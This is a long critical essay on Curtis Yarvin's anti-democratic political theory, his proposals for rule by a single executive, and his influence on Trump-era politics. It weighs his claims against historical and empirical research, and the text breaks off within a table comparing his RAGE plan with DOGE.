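# Curtis Yarvin on democracy, monarchy and his influence on the technology elite

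## Who Yarvin is and why he rejects democracy

Curtis Yarvin (born 1973) is an American computer programmer and political writer who wants to replace democratic government in the United States with rule by a single executive. In 2002 he began Urbit, a project to rebuild personal computing around small servers that their users control. He co-founded a company, Tlon, in 2013 to develop it, left in 2019 and returned in 2024. From 2007 to 2014 he published the blog Unqualified Reservations under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. Neoreaction, or the Dark Enlightenment, an online movement against democracy, grew out of the blog's readership. Since 2020 he has written the newsletter Gray Mirror under his own name. He had a small following for years before technology investors and Republican politicians, including Vice President JD Vance, began to mention him.

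Yarvin came to politics through the libertarian economists Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard, and he kept their habit of reasoning from first principles. Three other writers turned him against democracy. He took from Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian historian, the belief that order comes before liberty and that the able should rule. Carlyle mocked the idea of a crew steering its ship round Cape Horn by vote, and Yarvin was still using the analogy of ships and captains in 2025. James Burnham, an American ex-Trotskyist who wrote on power in the 1940s, convinced him that a minority governs every society, whatever its constitution says, so the useful question is which minority. He also adopted a comparison made by Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a libertarian economist, between a king, who owns his country and wants to pass it on in good condition, and an elected politician, who has the use of it for a few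 years.

Yarvin combined this reading with his background as a programmer. Writing as Moldbug in *Unqualified Reservations*, he defined modern reaction as a union of "the modern engineering mentality" with the political thought of the centuries before democracy. Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, similarly finds Yarvin's novelty in his blend of anti-democratic theory with a computational picture of society.

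### The case in four steps

Yarvin scatters his argument over very long posts full of jokes and digressions. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Contested power breeds conflict. "A Formalist Manifesto" (2007), the blog's first post, treats violence as the one political problem that matters and traces it to uncertainty: people fight when they do not know beforehand who would win. emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025), a critical reading with long quotations, sets out his remedy, formalism. List who controls what today, give each holder a certificate of ownership, and leave aside who deserves it. Violence then means any breach of the rule. The powers of government go on the list too. Yarvin describes the United States as a corporation whose owners nobody has identified, and he would issue shares in it to whoever holds real power, the New York Times included. Politics, on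 this view, is a standing fight over property without a clear title.

2. Elected officials do not control policy. The manifesto compares the president's effect on American actions with the Japanese emperor's effect on Japan's, and challenges readers to name one significant event in North America that followed from George W. Bush's defeat of John Kerry in 2004. Moldbug Abridged, a reader's condensed version of the early posts, gives the institutional reasoning. The New Deal of the 1930s created a civil-service state designed to resist democracy while it kept the republic's forms, as Augustus had kept Rome's. Members of Congress win re-election 98% of the time, and the White House, the only part of government still open to politics, has little domestic influence. Unqualified Reservations' *An Open Letter to Open-Minded Progressives*, a series from 2008, explains why voters never break the arrangement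 up. Progressives hate the Pentagon and cherish the State Department, conservatives do the reverse, and so no majority ever forms against the whole.

3. The Cathedral controls policy. This is Yarvin's name for the universities and the press, or "journalism plus academia", the short definition that Daily Kos' *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022) quotes. Hardly anyone knows government, history or economics at first hand, he argues, so people believe the institutions that they trust. The graduates of those institutions, whom he calls Brahmins after the Hindu caste, also draft public policy, typically in non-governmental organisations. Fox News might swing an election or two. An idea that takes hold at the New York Times reaches Fox News in twenty or thirty years.

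4. Dividing authority makes government larger and weaker. An official who holds a fragment of power needs allies to get anything done, and allies want jobs, programmes and a say of their own. The state therefore grows while its capacity to decide shrinks. One person with secure and complete authority would have nobody to buy off and could keep the state small. This is the libertarian strand in Yarvin's thought; the historian Joshua Tait describes his ideal as "maximum freedom in all things except politics".

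### Coordination with nobody in charge

Yarvin does not believe that anyone runs the Cathedral. Tablet's *Red Pill Prince Curtis Yarvin* quotes a passage describing its "mystery", which is that the prestigious intellectual institutions move together without any central organisation. He had the idea from the start. In a 2007 post reproduced in emptywheel's *Yarvin Explains Why He's Writing* (2025), he calls the press and universities "essentially one large institution" with few if any ideological quarrels inside it.

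Careers are part of the explanation, because the system rewards people who join and build alliances and offers little to those who refuse. The rest is selection among ideas, which Yarvin described most clearly in a 2021 Gray Mirror essay. If a professor argues that some problem calls for expert management, officials have every reason to consult and fund him, because his idea gives them work and importance. A professor who argues that nothing useful can be done offers them nothing. Over thousands of such choices about appointments and front pages, ideas that enlarge the role of experts crowd out the others, whether or not they are true.

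Yarvin chose the religious name deliberately. In his early posts he used programmers' terms, calling a shared set of beliefs a "kernel" and an institution that broadcasts it to people who trust it a "repeater". He argued that a church that drops its God but keeps its moral programme can escape the separation of church and state. He thinks that New England Protestantism did this and became progressivism. Unqualified Reservations' *OL9* (2008), the ninth part of the *Open Letter*, dwells on how Protestant churches merged once their members stopped caring about the old theological differences.

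Sympathisers stress that none of this requires a plot. Isegoria's *Moldbug's Cathedral is not a conspiracy, Anomaly UK explains* relays one blogger's argument that the Cathedral's defining feature is its lack of secrecy, since universities and newspapers exist to inform the public with authority. A 2022 survey of American journalists by Lars Willnat, David Weaver and Cleve Wilhoit supports part of the description of the Cathedral, as 36% called themselves Democrats and about 3% Republicans. But *Elite Coordination via the Consensus of Power*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that people rarely notice a dominant consensus while they share it, and find it crushing once their own opinions fall outside it.

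It is harder to tell whether the consensus is false. In the posts condensed in Moldbug Abridged, Yarvin says he trusts Harvard and Columbia on physics. Physicists also want promotion and the good opinion of colleagues, so those incentives alone cannot make a field unreliable. His theory has to be that closeness to power does, and he would need to show this subject by subject. Instead, he asks in Unqualified Reservations why people count the independence of former colonies as a success where civil war and poverty followed, why they admire some nationalisms and despise others, and why they give Nazi crimes more weight than communist ones. Even if all three accusations of double standards were fair, they would not show who makes American policy.

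### Governing badly, or not being a democracy

Yarvin combines two claims: that democracy governs badly, and that the United States is not a democracy. In The New York Times' *Curtis Yarvin Says Democracy Is Done. Powerful Conservatives Are Listening* (2025), David Marchese asked him why democracy is so bad. Yarvin answered that it is "very weak", and then that its merits matter less than whether Americans actually have it.

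Yarvin's claims are in tension. If professors, journalists and civil servants make policy, then the failures of American government are those of an unelected elite, and they are no evidence of how elected officials would govern with real power. The argument from conflict depends on elections deciding who holds power, since otherwise there would be nothing to fight over, but the arguments about powerless officials and the Cathedral depend on elections not deciding this. The argument about divided authority does not rely on either claim. It applies to any government that splits power, elected or not, but largely not to a democracy such as Britain's, where one parliamentary majority can legislate as it likes.

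Yarvin best joins the two by arguing that democracy decays. In his account, public opinion rules in a democracy, so power belongs to whoever forms that opinion. A secure dictator can ignore what his subjects think as long as they obey, but a democracy cannot. Somebody therefore always has a reason to manage opinion, and democracy turns into the Cathedral. In the interview he used this argument against his audience, saying that people who dislike populism and want experts and courts to set policy already endorse aristocracy. This is a good debating point and applies to some people, but not to anyone who wants experts to advise, politicians to decide and voters to be able to dismiss the politicians.

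One answer to the 2004 challenge is that dismissing Bush could have changed the Supreme Court. He appointed John Roberts and Samuel Alito in his second term, and Alito wrote the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. When Marchese raised the abortion ruling and the pandemic as effects of Donald Trump's presidency, Yarvin called the pandemic the better example and agreed that many things about it went differently because Trump was president. That concession does not fit well with the idea that the president is as idle as the emperor of Japan.

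The argument from conflict also has problems. An election is a rule for deciding who holds power, and by Yarvin's definition there is no violence when everyone follows a clear rule. His manifesto said Dubai, Singapore and Hong Kong had no political violence because they had no politics, but in 2019 Hong Kong had months of street fighting over how its people should be governed. He also told The New York Times that Europe between 1000 and 1750 had nothing like the chaos and violence of the democratic age. When Marchese brought up the French wars of religion, Yarvin replied that there was no massacre of Huguenots, but the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572 killed thousands. The Thirty Years' War killed millions in the next century. These wars support a link between contested power and bloodshed, but they took place under kings.

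Yarvin's favourite American example counts against his claim that divided authority makes government grow. He says that Franklin Roosevelt took absolute power and ran the New Deal like a startup, but he also dates the sprawling civil-service state to the New Deal. By his own account, then, concentrated authority produced big government. Stalin's Soviet Union is a stronger counterexample, because power was undivided and the state owned nearly everything. Yarvin replies that Hitler and Stalin belong to the democratic revolution and cannot be separated from it. But if every overgrown dictatorship counts as essentially democratic, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

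### Does policy follow the public?

Yarvin's example is mass immigration, which he told Marchese persists "despite strong majorities being against" it. In an older passage, which Isegoria's *The Cathedral is not mentioned in the Constitution* reposts, he says that stable majorities want to end immigration and deport illegal immigrants, but that no respectable politician will take up these policies for fear of the Cathedral.

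The record partly supports Yarvin. In the mid-1990s about 65% of Americans told Gallup that they wanted less immigration. A federal commission recommended cuts to legal immigration, but in 1996 Congress toughened enforcement and left legal immigration levels alone. However, the coalition that blocked the cuts included employers as well as immigrant-rights and religious groups, and employers are not part of the Cathedral. The majority for less immigration has not been stable either. Gallup's figure fell to 28% in 2020, rose to 55% in 2024 and dropped to 30% in 2025. These respondents also wanted less immigration, which is a much milder position than wanting none.

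The fate of the policy that the Cathedral supposedly wanted is a sharper test. Much of the press and the universities favoured legal status for immigrants already in the country illegally. The Senate passed a bill to grant it in 2013 by 68 votes to 32, but the House never voted on it. Trump then took up the position that no respectable politician would touch and won two presidential elections with it. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Border Patrol made fewer arrests at the Mexican border than in any year since 1970. Yarvin could answer that Trump is not respectable, but the example was supposed to show that elections cannot change policy, and here one did. The years of stalemate look more like the result of a system in which a bill can be blocked at many points. That supports his claim that American democracy is weak but counts against his claim about who rules in its place.

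The best-known research on the general question is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They compared these outcomes with the preferences of Americans at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income scale, and with the positions of major interest groups. Middle-income opinion appeared to be related to policy when considered alone. When the statistical model also included the other two groups, the independent effect of middle-income opinion fell to almost nothing, while the effects of affluent Americans and interest groups stayed substantial.

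That partly supports Yarvin, but the main reply is that rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page had acknowledged that ordinary citizens may often get what they want because the affluent happen to want it too. That is more worrying if one cares about whether citizens control policy than if one cares only about whether they get the policies they want.

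Either way, the study does not fit Yarvin's idea of the Cathedral well. Gilens and Page sorted people by income, whereas Yarvin insists that money does not make someone a Brahmin. The organised interests with the most influence in their data were business groups, and they did not measure the influence of professors or newspapers. A reader could accept their result and conclude that the United States is too responsive to wealth and that the obvious remedy is more democracy.

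### Race and slavery

Yarvin's statements on race have drawn attention throughout his career. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reports that he has called himself a "Sailerist", after Steve Sailer, a blogger who promotes theories of inherited racial difference, and that he used the word "negro" 29 times in one article. In 2009 he wrote that civil-rights programmes, applied to people with recent hunter-gatherer ancestry, had produced "absolute human garbage". In Current Affairs' *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries* (2022), the critic Elizabeth Sandifer says he wrote openly that Black people are genetically predisposed to make good slaves. She also says his system barely distinguishes an employee from a slave.

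Yarvin denies being a racist or defending slavery. In 2016, when his invitation to a programming conference caused an outcry, he wrote that he does not think all races are equally intelligent but rejects the idea that intelligence measures a person's worth. There is no good evidence for his claim about race and intelligence, since researchers have not shown that gaps in average test scores between racial groups are genetic. He can only partly excuse his writing as irony, because he told The New York Times both that he is trying to be less of a troll and that he was "completely serious" in 2007 and 2008 and still is.

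Marchese quoted Yarvin's old line that the Civil War had hardly made anyone's life more pleasant, including the lives of freed slaves. Yarvin defended it as a statement about populations, saying that living conditions for Black Southerners were at their worst between 1865 and 1875 and that Brazil abolished slavery without a civil war. The hardship after the war was real, but Brazil kept people enslaved until 1888, and his comparison leaves out the sale of children away from their parents, which Marchese immediately brought up.

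None of the four steps mentions race, and a reader could accept all of them while believing that all races are equal in ability. But racial equality is a leading example of a falsehood that Yarvin thinks the universities enforce, so if he is wrong about inheritance, he loses some of his main evidence against the Cathedral. His statements about race also make it easier for him to treat the vote as dispensable. He told Marchese that free speech is a freedom whereas the vote is a form of power, that he does not believe in voting at all, and that it mostly gives people an illusory sense of mattering. The history of the Black Americans he was discussing suggests otherwise. Southern states stripped most Black citizens of the vote in the decades after Reconstruction, which left them little means to resist segregation or to make sheriffs and juries protect them from lynching.

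## The government he proposes and the main objections

Yarvin first described his replacement for democracy as a kind of company. In Unqualified Reservations' *Against political freedom* (2007), he called it neocameralism, after the governing doctrine of Frederick the Great's Prussia, and defined the state as "a business which owns a country". Investors would hold shares, each carrying one vote and a fixed fraction of the profit, and elect a board to hire and fire the managers. Residents would be customers without a vote, but Yarvin thought a government this secure would let them say and print what they liked.

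He worked out the details in *Patchwork* (2008), a series of posts reprinted in Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader*. Tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny sovereign states, called realms, would replace today's countries. He dropped the board because he saw it as one more thing that could go wrong. Anonymous shareholders choose a single executive, the Delegate, who makes the laws, hears the final appeals and commands the security forces. Shareholders with a majority of the shares can dismiss him at any time for any reason. Yarvin would probably bar residents from owning shares, since they might vote for policies that suited them as residents but cost the other owners money.

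Under Yarvin's proposal, each resident signs a contract with the realm. The resident promises to keep the peace, and the realm promises to protect him, compensate him for crimes against him and let him leave with his property. He also accepts iris scans, a genetic record and constant tracking. No court can force the realm to keep its promises. Yarvin argues that this is true of every state, because a supreme court that could overrule the government would itself be the government.

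The best argument for the design is that shareholders who want quite different things from life can still agree that they want their shares to go up. Yarvin wrote that he would always choose a morally responsible government over a financially responsible one, but that nobody knows how to build a morally responsible one. In his view, constitutions fail because somebody has to interpret them, and that person then holds the final power. People who agree that a government should be good will also disagree about what good means, and then politics starts again.

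### When profit protects residents

An invented example shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose a realm makes a yearly profit of $5 billion and investors value it at 20 times that, or $100 billion. The Delegate imposes a one-time levy, frightened residents move away, and yearly profit falls by $1 billion. The levy has raised $5 billion but cut the realm's value by $20 billion, so the owners have good reason to dismiss him.

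If residents instead cannot leave and go on working as before, profit stays the same, the levy is pure gain, and the owners should want another one the next year. Between these extremes, the owners gain from the levy whenever it reduces the realm's yearly profit by less than $250 million. The residents' safety therefore depends on how many of them are able to leave.

It also depends on how long the owners expect to keep the realm. If they feared losing it within a few years, they might value it at only three times its profit, and would give up $3 billion to get $5 billion. This is the soundest part of the contrast between kings and short-term rulers that Yarvin took from Hoppe. He also applies it to dictators, whom he compares to gangsters. A dictator who expects a coup has a reason to grab what he can. The economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument in 1993 about bandits who settle down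 and bandits who move on.

Yarvin recognized how heavily his proposal depends on residents' freedom to leave, writing that without it they would in effect be slaves. He expected the profit motive to protect this freedom as well, because trapped people work badly, visitors stay away, and North Korea is worth far less than South Korea. But the Kim family has kept North Korea closed for more than seventy years, and a ruler may well prefer owning a poor country to losing a rich one. Yarvin could answer that the Kims have no shareholders above them, but then the residents' safety depends on the shareholders' ability to control the ruler.

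Even where the border is open, the right to leave does little to protect some people. A homeowner who flees a badly run realm has to sell at a price that bad government has already pushed down. A poor or sick person has to find another realm that will admit him. If his care costs more than he will ever pay in tax, his departure raises his old realm's profit, so threatening to leave gives him no protection.

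Yarvin discussed this problem at length. After joking about turning such people into biodiesel, he proposed a "humane alternative to genocide", which was to seal them in permanent solitary confinement with access to a virtual world. He thought this would rarely be necessary because charities would take charge of most of them first. His more serious suggestion was to give charities shares in the realm, so that a group such as a medical fund could live on dividends and stop lobbying for a budget. That might work, but only if the state's founders chose to do it, since Yarvin left the first distribution of shares to them.

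Yarvin admitted that nobody had tried any of this, and named the chartered companies of the colonial era as perhaps the closest precedent. The English East India Company, whose shareholders in London elected its directors, won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, put the deaths at a third or more of the population and reported that the Company had still collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. In 1773 it needed a loan from the British government to stay solvent. Yarvin could fairly object that the Company held its charter from a king and that Bengal's peasants had no competing realm to move to. The shareholders did not protect these peasants, who were in the same position as the residents in the second half of the example.

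### Locks on the guns

A Delegate with total power might refuse to be dismissed, so Yarvin proposes a cryptographic lock on every weapon. The system uses secret sharing, a technique from 1979 that splits a key into pieces so that only a large enough group of holders can rebuild it. The shareholders hold the pieces of a root key, which they must use regularly to renew the Delegate's authority. The Delegate's key authorises the commanders, and so on down to the individual gun. If he rebels, the shareholders authorise a successor, and only troops who obey the successor have working weapons. Yarvin allows a few days for the new Delegate to have the old one "captured and shot".

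In an exchange on Econlib (2009), a commenter objected that rival generals and secessions had plagued governments before democracy. He said the great merit of the American system was that it gave the armed forces one obvious authority to rally around. Yarvin replied that technology now "obviates loyalty", and that the American system was decaying anyway.

Cryptography can prove who gave an order, but it cannot stop a mechanic from removing a weapon's lock or the Delegate from quietly buying guns without one. The Delegate also supervises the engineers who maintain the locks and the accountants who tell the shareholders how the realm is doing, so he could steal for years before they saw a reason to act. In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander considers whether the Delegate could arrest and torture the people with the keys, and suggests that they could live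 abroad and keep their identities and votes secret. But if nobody knows who owns the shares, nobody can rule out that a foreign government has bought 51% of them, or that the Delegate has done so himself with the realm's money.

### The monarch without the shareholders

Since 2020, Yarvin has kept the ruler in his writing but dropped most of this machinery. Gray Mirror's *#4*, his chapter on the principles of a new regime, pairs detachment from present-day politics with "absolutism". In *#5*, he sets political difficulty aside and considers what an ideal government would do with powers like Stalin's. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* describes a 2021 scenario in which the monarch is a celebrated founder of two companies who runs a "startup state" with a crew of West Coast outsiders. In the 2025 interviews, Yarvin simply wanted a chief executive in charge of Washington.

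The change of scale matters as much as the absence of shareholders. A city-state resident who dislikes the Delegate might move a few miles, but an American who disliked a national monarch would have to emigrate, which few of the country's 340 million people could easily do. The levy that ruined the owners in the example would therefore be much less risky for a national monarch.

Alexander accuses Yarvin of abandoning his own safeguards once his ideas came close to power. He argues that Yarvin, in his old posts as Moldbug, thought a populist dictatorship would end in disaster unless three conditions held: nobody had elected the ruler, a board could remove him, and he governed one small state among many that competed for people and capital. Yarvin also told his followers to avoid all political activism, partly to guard against producing another Hitler. Alexander lists sixteen tests from the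 old posts and finds that Donald Trump's administration passes none of them.

The score is a little unfair, since one of the tests is that reactionary blogs attract no hostile attention. Alexander also relies on the board, which Yarvin had already dropped from his proposal by late 2008, though shareholders with the power to dismiss the chief executive would have served the same purpose. Alexander's main point still holds. The company in Yarvin's old posts had owners who could dismiss the chief executive, and he now recommends a chief executive without that check.

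In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 381*, Yarvin accepted that he had changed his mind and said he had worried about authoritarian populism in 2008 because "I was a libtard and a coward". He called his present attitude "corrected". Cowardice might explain why he gave the warnings, but it does not refute the argument behind them, which was that a leader who takes power through a mass movement has to keep rewarding the people who put him there.

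*Patchwork* describes a finished system and openly skips the question of how to reach it. Yarvin could therefore offer a better defence, that a strongman might be a stage on the way. But a ruler who has made himself secure has no obvious reason to give shareholders the means to have him shot. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained more generally that a protection against tyranny is useless if hardly anyone could fully implement it.

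### Is Apple a monarchy?

In his most popular argument, Yarvin tells people to look around the room and notice how many of the things in it were made by monarchies, by which he means companies. His example is a laptop made by Apple, which one person runs. He asks them to imagine a laptop from the "California Department of Computing" instead. He thinks a chief executive picked at random from the Fortune 500 would govern much better than Washington does now. He also extends Carlyle's ship analogy to aircraft, where one captain is in charge and mistakes can kill.

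This argument has some merit, since large organisations do find it hard to act when nobody can take a final decision. In *Patchwork*, Yarvin also argued that if firms worked better when run by a committee, a legislature or their own customers, somebody would have built one that way and driven the others out of business.

Marchese told Yarvin that this was a simplistic way to think about government. Yarvin answered that he had been a chief executive himself and understood the job better than most people. That experience gives his views on companies some weight, but Alexander objects that a company and a state have different problems to solve. Companies can manage without a separation of powers because they operate inside a state that has one. If Apple's chief executive kept all the profits, the shareholders could sue, and the American government would enforce the judgment. But when the head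 of the government seizes somebody's property, the police who would have to enforce a judgment against him work for him.

This also weakens the argument from competition. Firms with a strong boss have outcompeted other kinds of firm in places where courts protect investors, workers can resign and customers can shop elsewhere. When a boss does badly anyway, the firm goes bankrupt and competitors take over its customers, a process few people would want for a country.

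The example of the captain supports Yarvin's proposal less than it seems to, because airlines no longer treat a captain's judgment as final in the way that Yarvin wants for a state. In 1977 a KLM captain at Tenerife began his take-off without clearance. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway, but the captain dismissed the question, and 583 people died in the collision. Airlines afterwards kept one person in command but trained junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen.

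The economist Glen Weyl, who debated Yarvin in September 2025, has long worked on making democracies more capable. In *Plurality* (2024), he and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describe how Taiwan consulted the public about Uber in 2015. Software grouped participants by opinion and identified statements that opposing groups accepted, and officials drew on these when they wrote the rules. In this case, a democracy reached a decision on a contested question without giving anyone a chief executive's powers. However, the exercise was small and only advisory, so it is weak evidence about how to run a whole country.

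### Washington, Lincoln and Roosevelt

Yarvin's other popular argument is that Americans have lived under this kind of government before and liked it. He told Marchese that George Washington, Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt were "basically national C.E.O.s" who ran the government from the top down. He compared Washington's administration to a startup, with Alexander Hamilton as the founder who did the work. He interpreted Roosevelt's first inaugural address as a threat to take absolute power if Congress did not give it to him. Marchese asked whether he meant that the country had already had something like a dictator and need not fear another. Yarvin said he wanted people to look at where power had really been.

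All three men did stretch the powers of the presidency. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court, and enlarged the army before Congress had approved either step. Roosevelt got sweeping emergency laws through Congress within weeks of taking office. If Lincoln had waited for everyone to agree, he might have lost the Civil War.

Hamilton, Lincoln and Roosevelt also met resistance that no Delegate would have to tolerate. The House at first rejected Hamilton's plan for the federal government to take over the states' debts, and it passed only after a bargain that put the capital on the Potomac. In August 1864 Lincoln expected to lose the coming election, and he wrote a private pledge to cooperate with the man who beat him. The Supreme Court struck down the centrepiece of Roosevelt's industrial policy in 1935. Two years later he tried to add justices to the Court,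 and the Senate blocked the plan even though his own party held about three-quarters of the seats.

Roosevelt did prevail over the Supreme Court, which began to uphold his laws in 1937 and most of whose members he went on to appoint, but he did it by winning elections and outlasting the judges. In his inaugural address, he said that he would ask Congress for "broad Executive power" if other measures failed. Yarvin has also chosen three of the most admired presidents out of more than forty. James Buchanan and Herbert Hoover held the same office, and voters were able to replace Hoover with Roosevelt. The three cases are good evidence that an elected president can be forceful in an emergency, but they provide little evidence about a ruler whom nobody can vote out.

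### How one-person rule has performed

The best-known recent study of regime type and prosperity is *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson. It compared countries that became democratic with those that did not, using data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Dictatorships often fall during a slump, and the recovery can make the new democracy look better than it is, so the study adjusted for each country's income in the preceding years. It also used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to isolate political changes that a country's own economy had not caused. It found that becoming democratic raised a country's GDP per person by about 20% after 25 years. That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is easy to miss in any one country.

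Earlier research was less favourable to democracy, but it did not find a general advantage for autocracy either. Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ali Ulubaşoğlu pooled 84 studies in 2008 and found no direct effect of democracy on growth, positive or negative, though they did find indirect benefits through education and stability.

Official figures may also overstate growth in autocracies. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared reported growth in 184 countries with changes in satellite measurements of their night-time lights between 1992 and 2013. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. Lights are a rough measure, and economies differ in how much light they give off, but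 the pattern held when he accounted for many such differences.

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, so the timing of their deaths was close to random. They reported in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) that economic growth changed markedly after the deaths of autocrats and hardly at all after the deaths of democratic leaders. Yarvin can take this as support, because it suggests that a strong ruler does steer the country. But it also means that a bad autocrat does more damage than a bad democratic leader, so a great deal depends on how the ruler gains and loses power.

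None of these samples contains a neocameralist state. Yarvin could reply that the studies lump secure kings together with the gangsters he condemns, and that we can't learn much about a new kind of government from the average performance of older kinds. That is a fair defence of the 2008 design, but a much weaker defence of the CEO-monarch, who has no shareholders above him and no neighbouring realms competing for his subjects. Without those constraints, his government is close to the kind that the studies did measure.

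Yarvin prefers to point to successes such as Singapore, where GDP per person rose from about $500 in 1965 to about $90,000 in 2024. Any theory of government has to account for that growth. But Singapore holds elections, and after the ruling party's share of the vote fell to 60% in 2011, the lowest since independence, the government slowed the inflow of foreign workers and spent more on welfare. Yarvin himself wrote in 2007 that Singapore and Dubai were "not neocameralist paradises", because Singapore in particular worked so hard to suppress politics.

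Dubai comes closer to his model. A hereditary ruler governs it much like a business. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, and many of them left when property prices crashed in 2009. That December Abu Dhabi lent Dubai $10 billion to avoid a default. A realm in Yarvin's patchwork would have no richer partner to bail it out. Leaving has also been much easier for bankers than for construction workers, whose employers have often kept their passports.

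China under Deng Xiaoping, another of Yarvin's cases, officially grew by more than 9% a year after 1978. Even if the figures were inflated by the average Martínez found, that growth would be extraordinary. But the same party, with the same monopoly of power, had caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people under Mao two decades earlier. In response to Mao's rule, Deng shared power with other elders and never took the top post in either the party or the state, and the constitution of 1982 limited the president to two terms. When Xi Jinping had the limit removed in 2018, China had no equivalent of Yarvin's shareholders who could object.

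## How he wants the system replaced, and his verdict on Trump's second term

Writing as Moldbug, Yarvin told readers who wanted a new regime not to fight for one. This policy, which he called passivism in *A Gentle Introduction to Unqualified Reservations* (2009), ruled out demonstrations, lawsuits, campaign donations and new parties as well as violence. He argued that someone who wants other people to live under a government they cannot influence should first accept that position himself. He also thought that right-wing activism backfires because it gives progressives an enemy to unite against.

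His alternative had three steps: become worthy, accept power, rule. Becoming worthy meant building a rival to the universities, which he called the Antiversity, and making it so reliable that the public would trust it over Harvard. Yarvin explained how a group might come to deserve power, but the second step is a problem because the people who hold power have little reason to give it to whoever deserves it. In his later plans, he tries to solve this problem.

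### Pensions, then emergency powers

In a 2012 conference talk, "How to Reboot the US Government", Yarvin proposed RAGE, short for "Retire All Government Employees". He wanted to dismiss the entire civil service, close the agencies and put a national chief executive in charge. The Nerd Reich's *'Reboot' Revealed* quotes him saying that Americans who want to change their government will have to "get over their dictator phobia". He had argued for retiring civil servants since 2008, as The Bulwark points out, and he wanted to change the regime, not to save money. In 2014 Justine Tunney, a Google engineer, turned the idea into a White House petition, according to an article reprinted in Barmé's *Contra Trump* (2025). The petition asked the government to retire its employees on full pensions and put a technology executive in charge.

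According to Prokop (2022), in *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?*, the pensions were meant to stop the old staff from making trouble. This is one of the more sensible parts of the plan. When American officials dissolved Iraq's army in 2003, they at first offered the soldiers no pay, and some later joined the insurgency. But the Americans also purged senior members of the ruling party from the ministries, which lost people who knew how to run them, and pensions would not solve that problem. emptywheel's *Yarvin on Trump and His Henchmen* (2025) raises a similar objection from Yarvin's own trade, software, where a company replacing a computer system runs the old one beside the new one until the new one works. By 2022 Yarvin wanted the incoming president to design the new government and hire much of its staff in the about eleven weeks between the election and the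 inauguration.

In 2016 Yarvin still kept his distance from mass politics. Tablet recounts that he called Trump a "throwback" and criticised populist rallies. By May 2021 he thought crowds could be useful. That month he spent nearly two hours talking with Michael Anton, who had served on Trump's National Security Council, on a podcast of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank. Anton had already written about "Caesarism", which he defined as authoritarian one-man rule "partially legitimized by necessity" once republican government has broken down. The Drainage Ditch Review's *He’s anti-democracy and pro-Trump* (2024) reposts Anton's passage.

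Damon Linker described the conversation in detail in The Week's *The intellectual right contemplates an 'American Caesar'*. Yarvin's candidate campaigns on a promise to take emergency powers and declares the emergency in his inaugural address. He takes command of the National Guard in every state, and sympathetic police officers put on armbands. If an agency refuses his orders, he uses a phone app to send his supporters to surround its building. Yarvin told Anton that the president should cut off the agencies' money instead of trying to control them through appointments, and that Harvard and the New York Times should be gone by the start of April. Yarvin's first choice for president was Elon Musk, whom the Constitution bars because he was born in South Africa.

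Anton objected that this was an age-old move. In the clip The New York Times played in its interview, he described it as a plan to "gain power lawfully through an election" and then use it unlawfully. Yarvin answered that it would not be unlawful, because the president would have declared an emergency and the voters would have approved it beforehand.

That reply does not answer the objection. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency must name the laws he is relying on, and none of those laws lets him close a newspaper or abolish a state government. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing the steel mills. Yarvin's real answer is to take away judges' authority. He has suggested that a president announce that *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the Supreme Court claimed the power to strike down laws,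 was wrongly decided, and treat later rulings as advice. Anton did not press him on this. Linker complains that Anton joked about his institute's loyalty to the American founders but raised only practical objections.

In "The Butterfly Revolution", a 2022 Gray Mirror post, Yarvin proposed dividing the leadership of the country between two people. According to The Nerd Reich, Trump would be "chairman of the board" and would choose someone else to run the country as chief executive. This restores a little of the old design, since someone could dismiss the chief executive, but no shareholders stand above the chairman. Under Yarvin's plan, the president would also pick a loyal candidate for every seat in Congress and use the app to win the primaries, which would end the threat of impeachment and create what Yarvin called a "parliamentary dictatorship". He did not expect Trump to do any of this,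 though he thought someone worthy of the task should.

He insists that the change should be bloodless and models it on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. This is a poor comparison. The crowds in Leipzig and Prague demanded free elections, and their rulers gave way partly because Moscow would no longer send troops to save them. An American president who set aside Congress and the courts would face tens of millions of people who had voted against him and had state governments on their side.

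### RAGE and DOGE compared

DOGE began work on the day of Trump's second inauguration. The table compares it with RAGE, including the details Yarvin had added by 2022.

| | RAGE | DOGE |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | End the existing regime | Cut spending, by $2 trillion in Musk's first promise, and modernise government software |
| Legal authority | A president who treats court rulings as advice | An executive order; agency heads formally made the dismissals |
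| Jobs | All of them | About 317,000 people left federal jobs in 2025 and 68,000 joined, from a workforce of about 2.4 million |
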